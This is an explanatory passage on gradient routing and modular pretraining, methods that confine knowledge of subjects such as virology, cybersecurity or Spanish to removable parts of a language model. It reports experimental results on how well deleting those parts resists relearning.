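A developer who trains a model from scratch can decide in advance where it will store a skill. Cloud and colleagues do this with gradient routing, which controls the parts of a network that learn from each piece of data. Normally, every weight that influenced a prediction changes to make it better. With gradient routing, the developer replaces a layer's activations a with

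m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

where m contains a 1 for each neuron that may learn from the current token and a 0 for the rest. The function stop returns its input unchanged but blocks the learning signal. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction is the same as before, but the signal passes only through the chosen neurons.

To make a skill removable, the researchers add neurons to some layers, route examples of the skill to them during training, and delete them afterward. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words about viruses and biology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on text about biological hazards by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary text by even more, 1.94. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and retrained it on two hazardous documents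 to see whether the knowledge would return. The loss on hazardous text stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Routing therefore concentrated the hazardous knowledge in the chosen neurons, but deleting them also removed much of what the model needed for ordinary text.

Shilov and colleagues refined the method. In their biology experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Only the reserved parts learned from articles about biology. They switched the reserved parts off for a sample of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without those parts. The whole model learned from the remaining articles as usual.

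After training, the researchers set the reserved parts of the model to zero. The model then resisted relearning about as well as one trained without biology and neighboring subjects, and both needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover. Leaving out only the articles labeled as biology was slightly less effective, and that model needed 85 million. The model with reserved parts needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same loss on general subjects.

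Placing a skill during training can also work when many examples lack labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories but left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved neurons begin to specialize, they help to predict similar unlabeled text, so other neurons learn less of it. Among models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less of the unlabeled material into the rest of the network.

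In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several skills at once. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch modules on and off to offer different users different versions of the model. The researchers measured each version's knowledge of a subject with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on that subject. When half the training data lacked labels, the ratio for switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained without the labeled examples.

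A model can have a ratio of 0.60 on a subject it is supposed to lack because much of the ability to predict a virology paper, for example, comes from general knowledge of English and scientific writing, which the model keeps. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with complete labels, the ratio for removed subjects fell as size increased, and the modular models stayed close to models that had never seen those subjects. The results for the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models come from one training run each.

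These methods largely avoid the problem of recurrence because the developer chooses where the module goes. Most of Roland and colleagues' results are averages over three training runs, and the virology module was in the same place in every run. The individual neurons inside the module could still differ between runs, but an engineer who deletes the whole module does not need to know what each one does. On a new model, the engineer does not have to search for units or decide how many to remove, but still has to run the tests.

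In exchange, the developer has to choose the skills before training and label at least some of the training data. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, or whether it would hold in the largest models. Someone who receives a finished model cannot use these pretraining methods. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, address unwanted behavior that a model might learn during later training. They add new neurons to a pretrained model, steer the behavior into them as it develops, and then delete the neurons.
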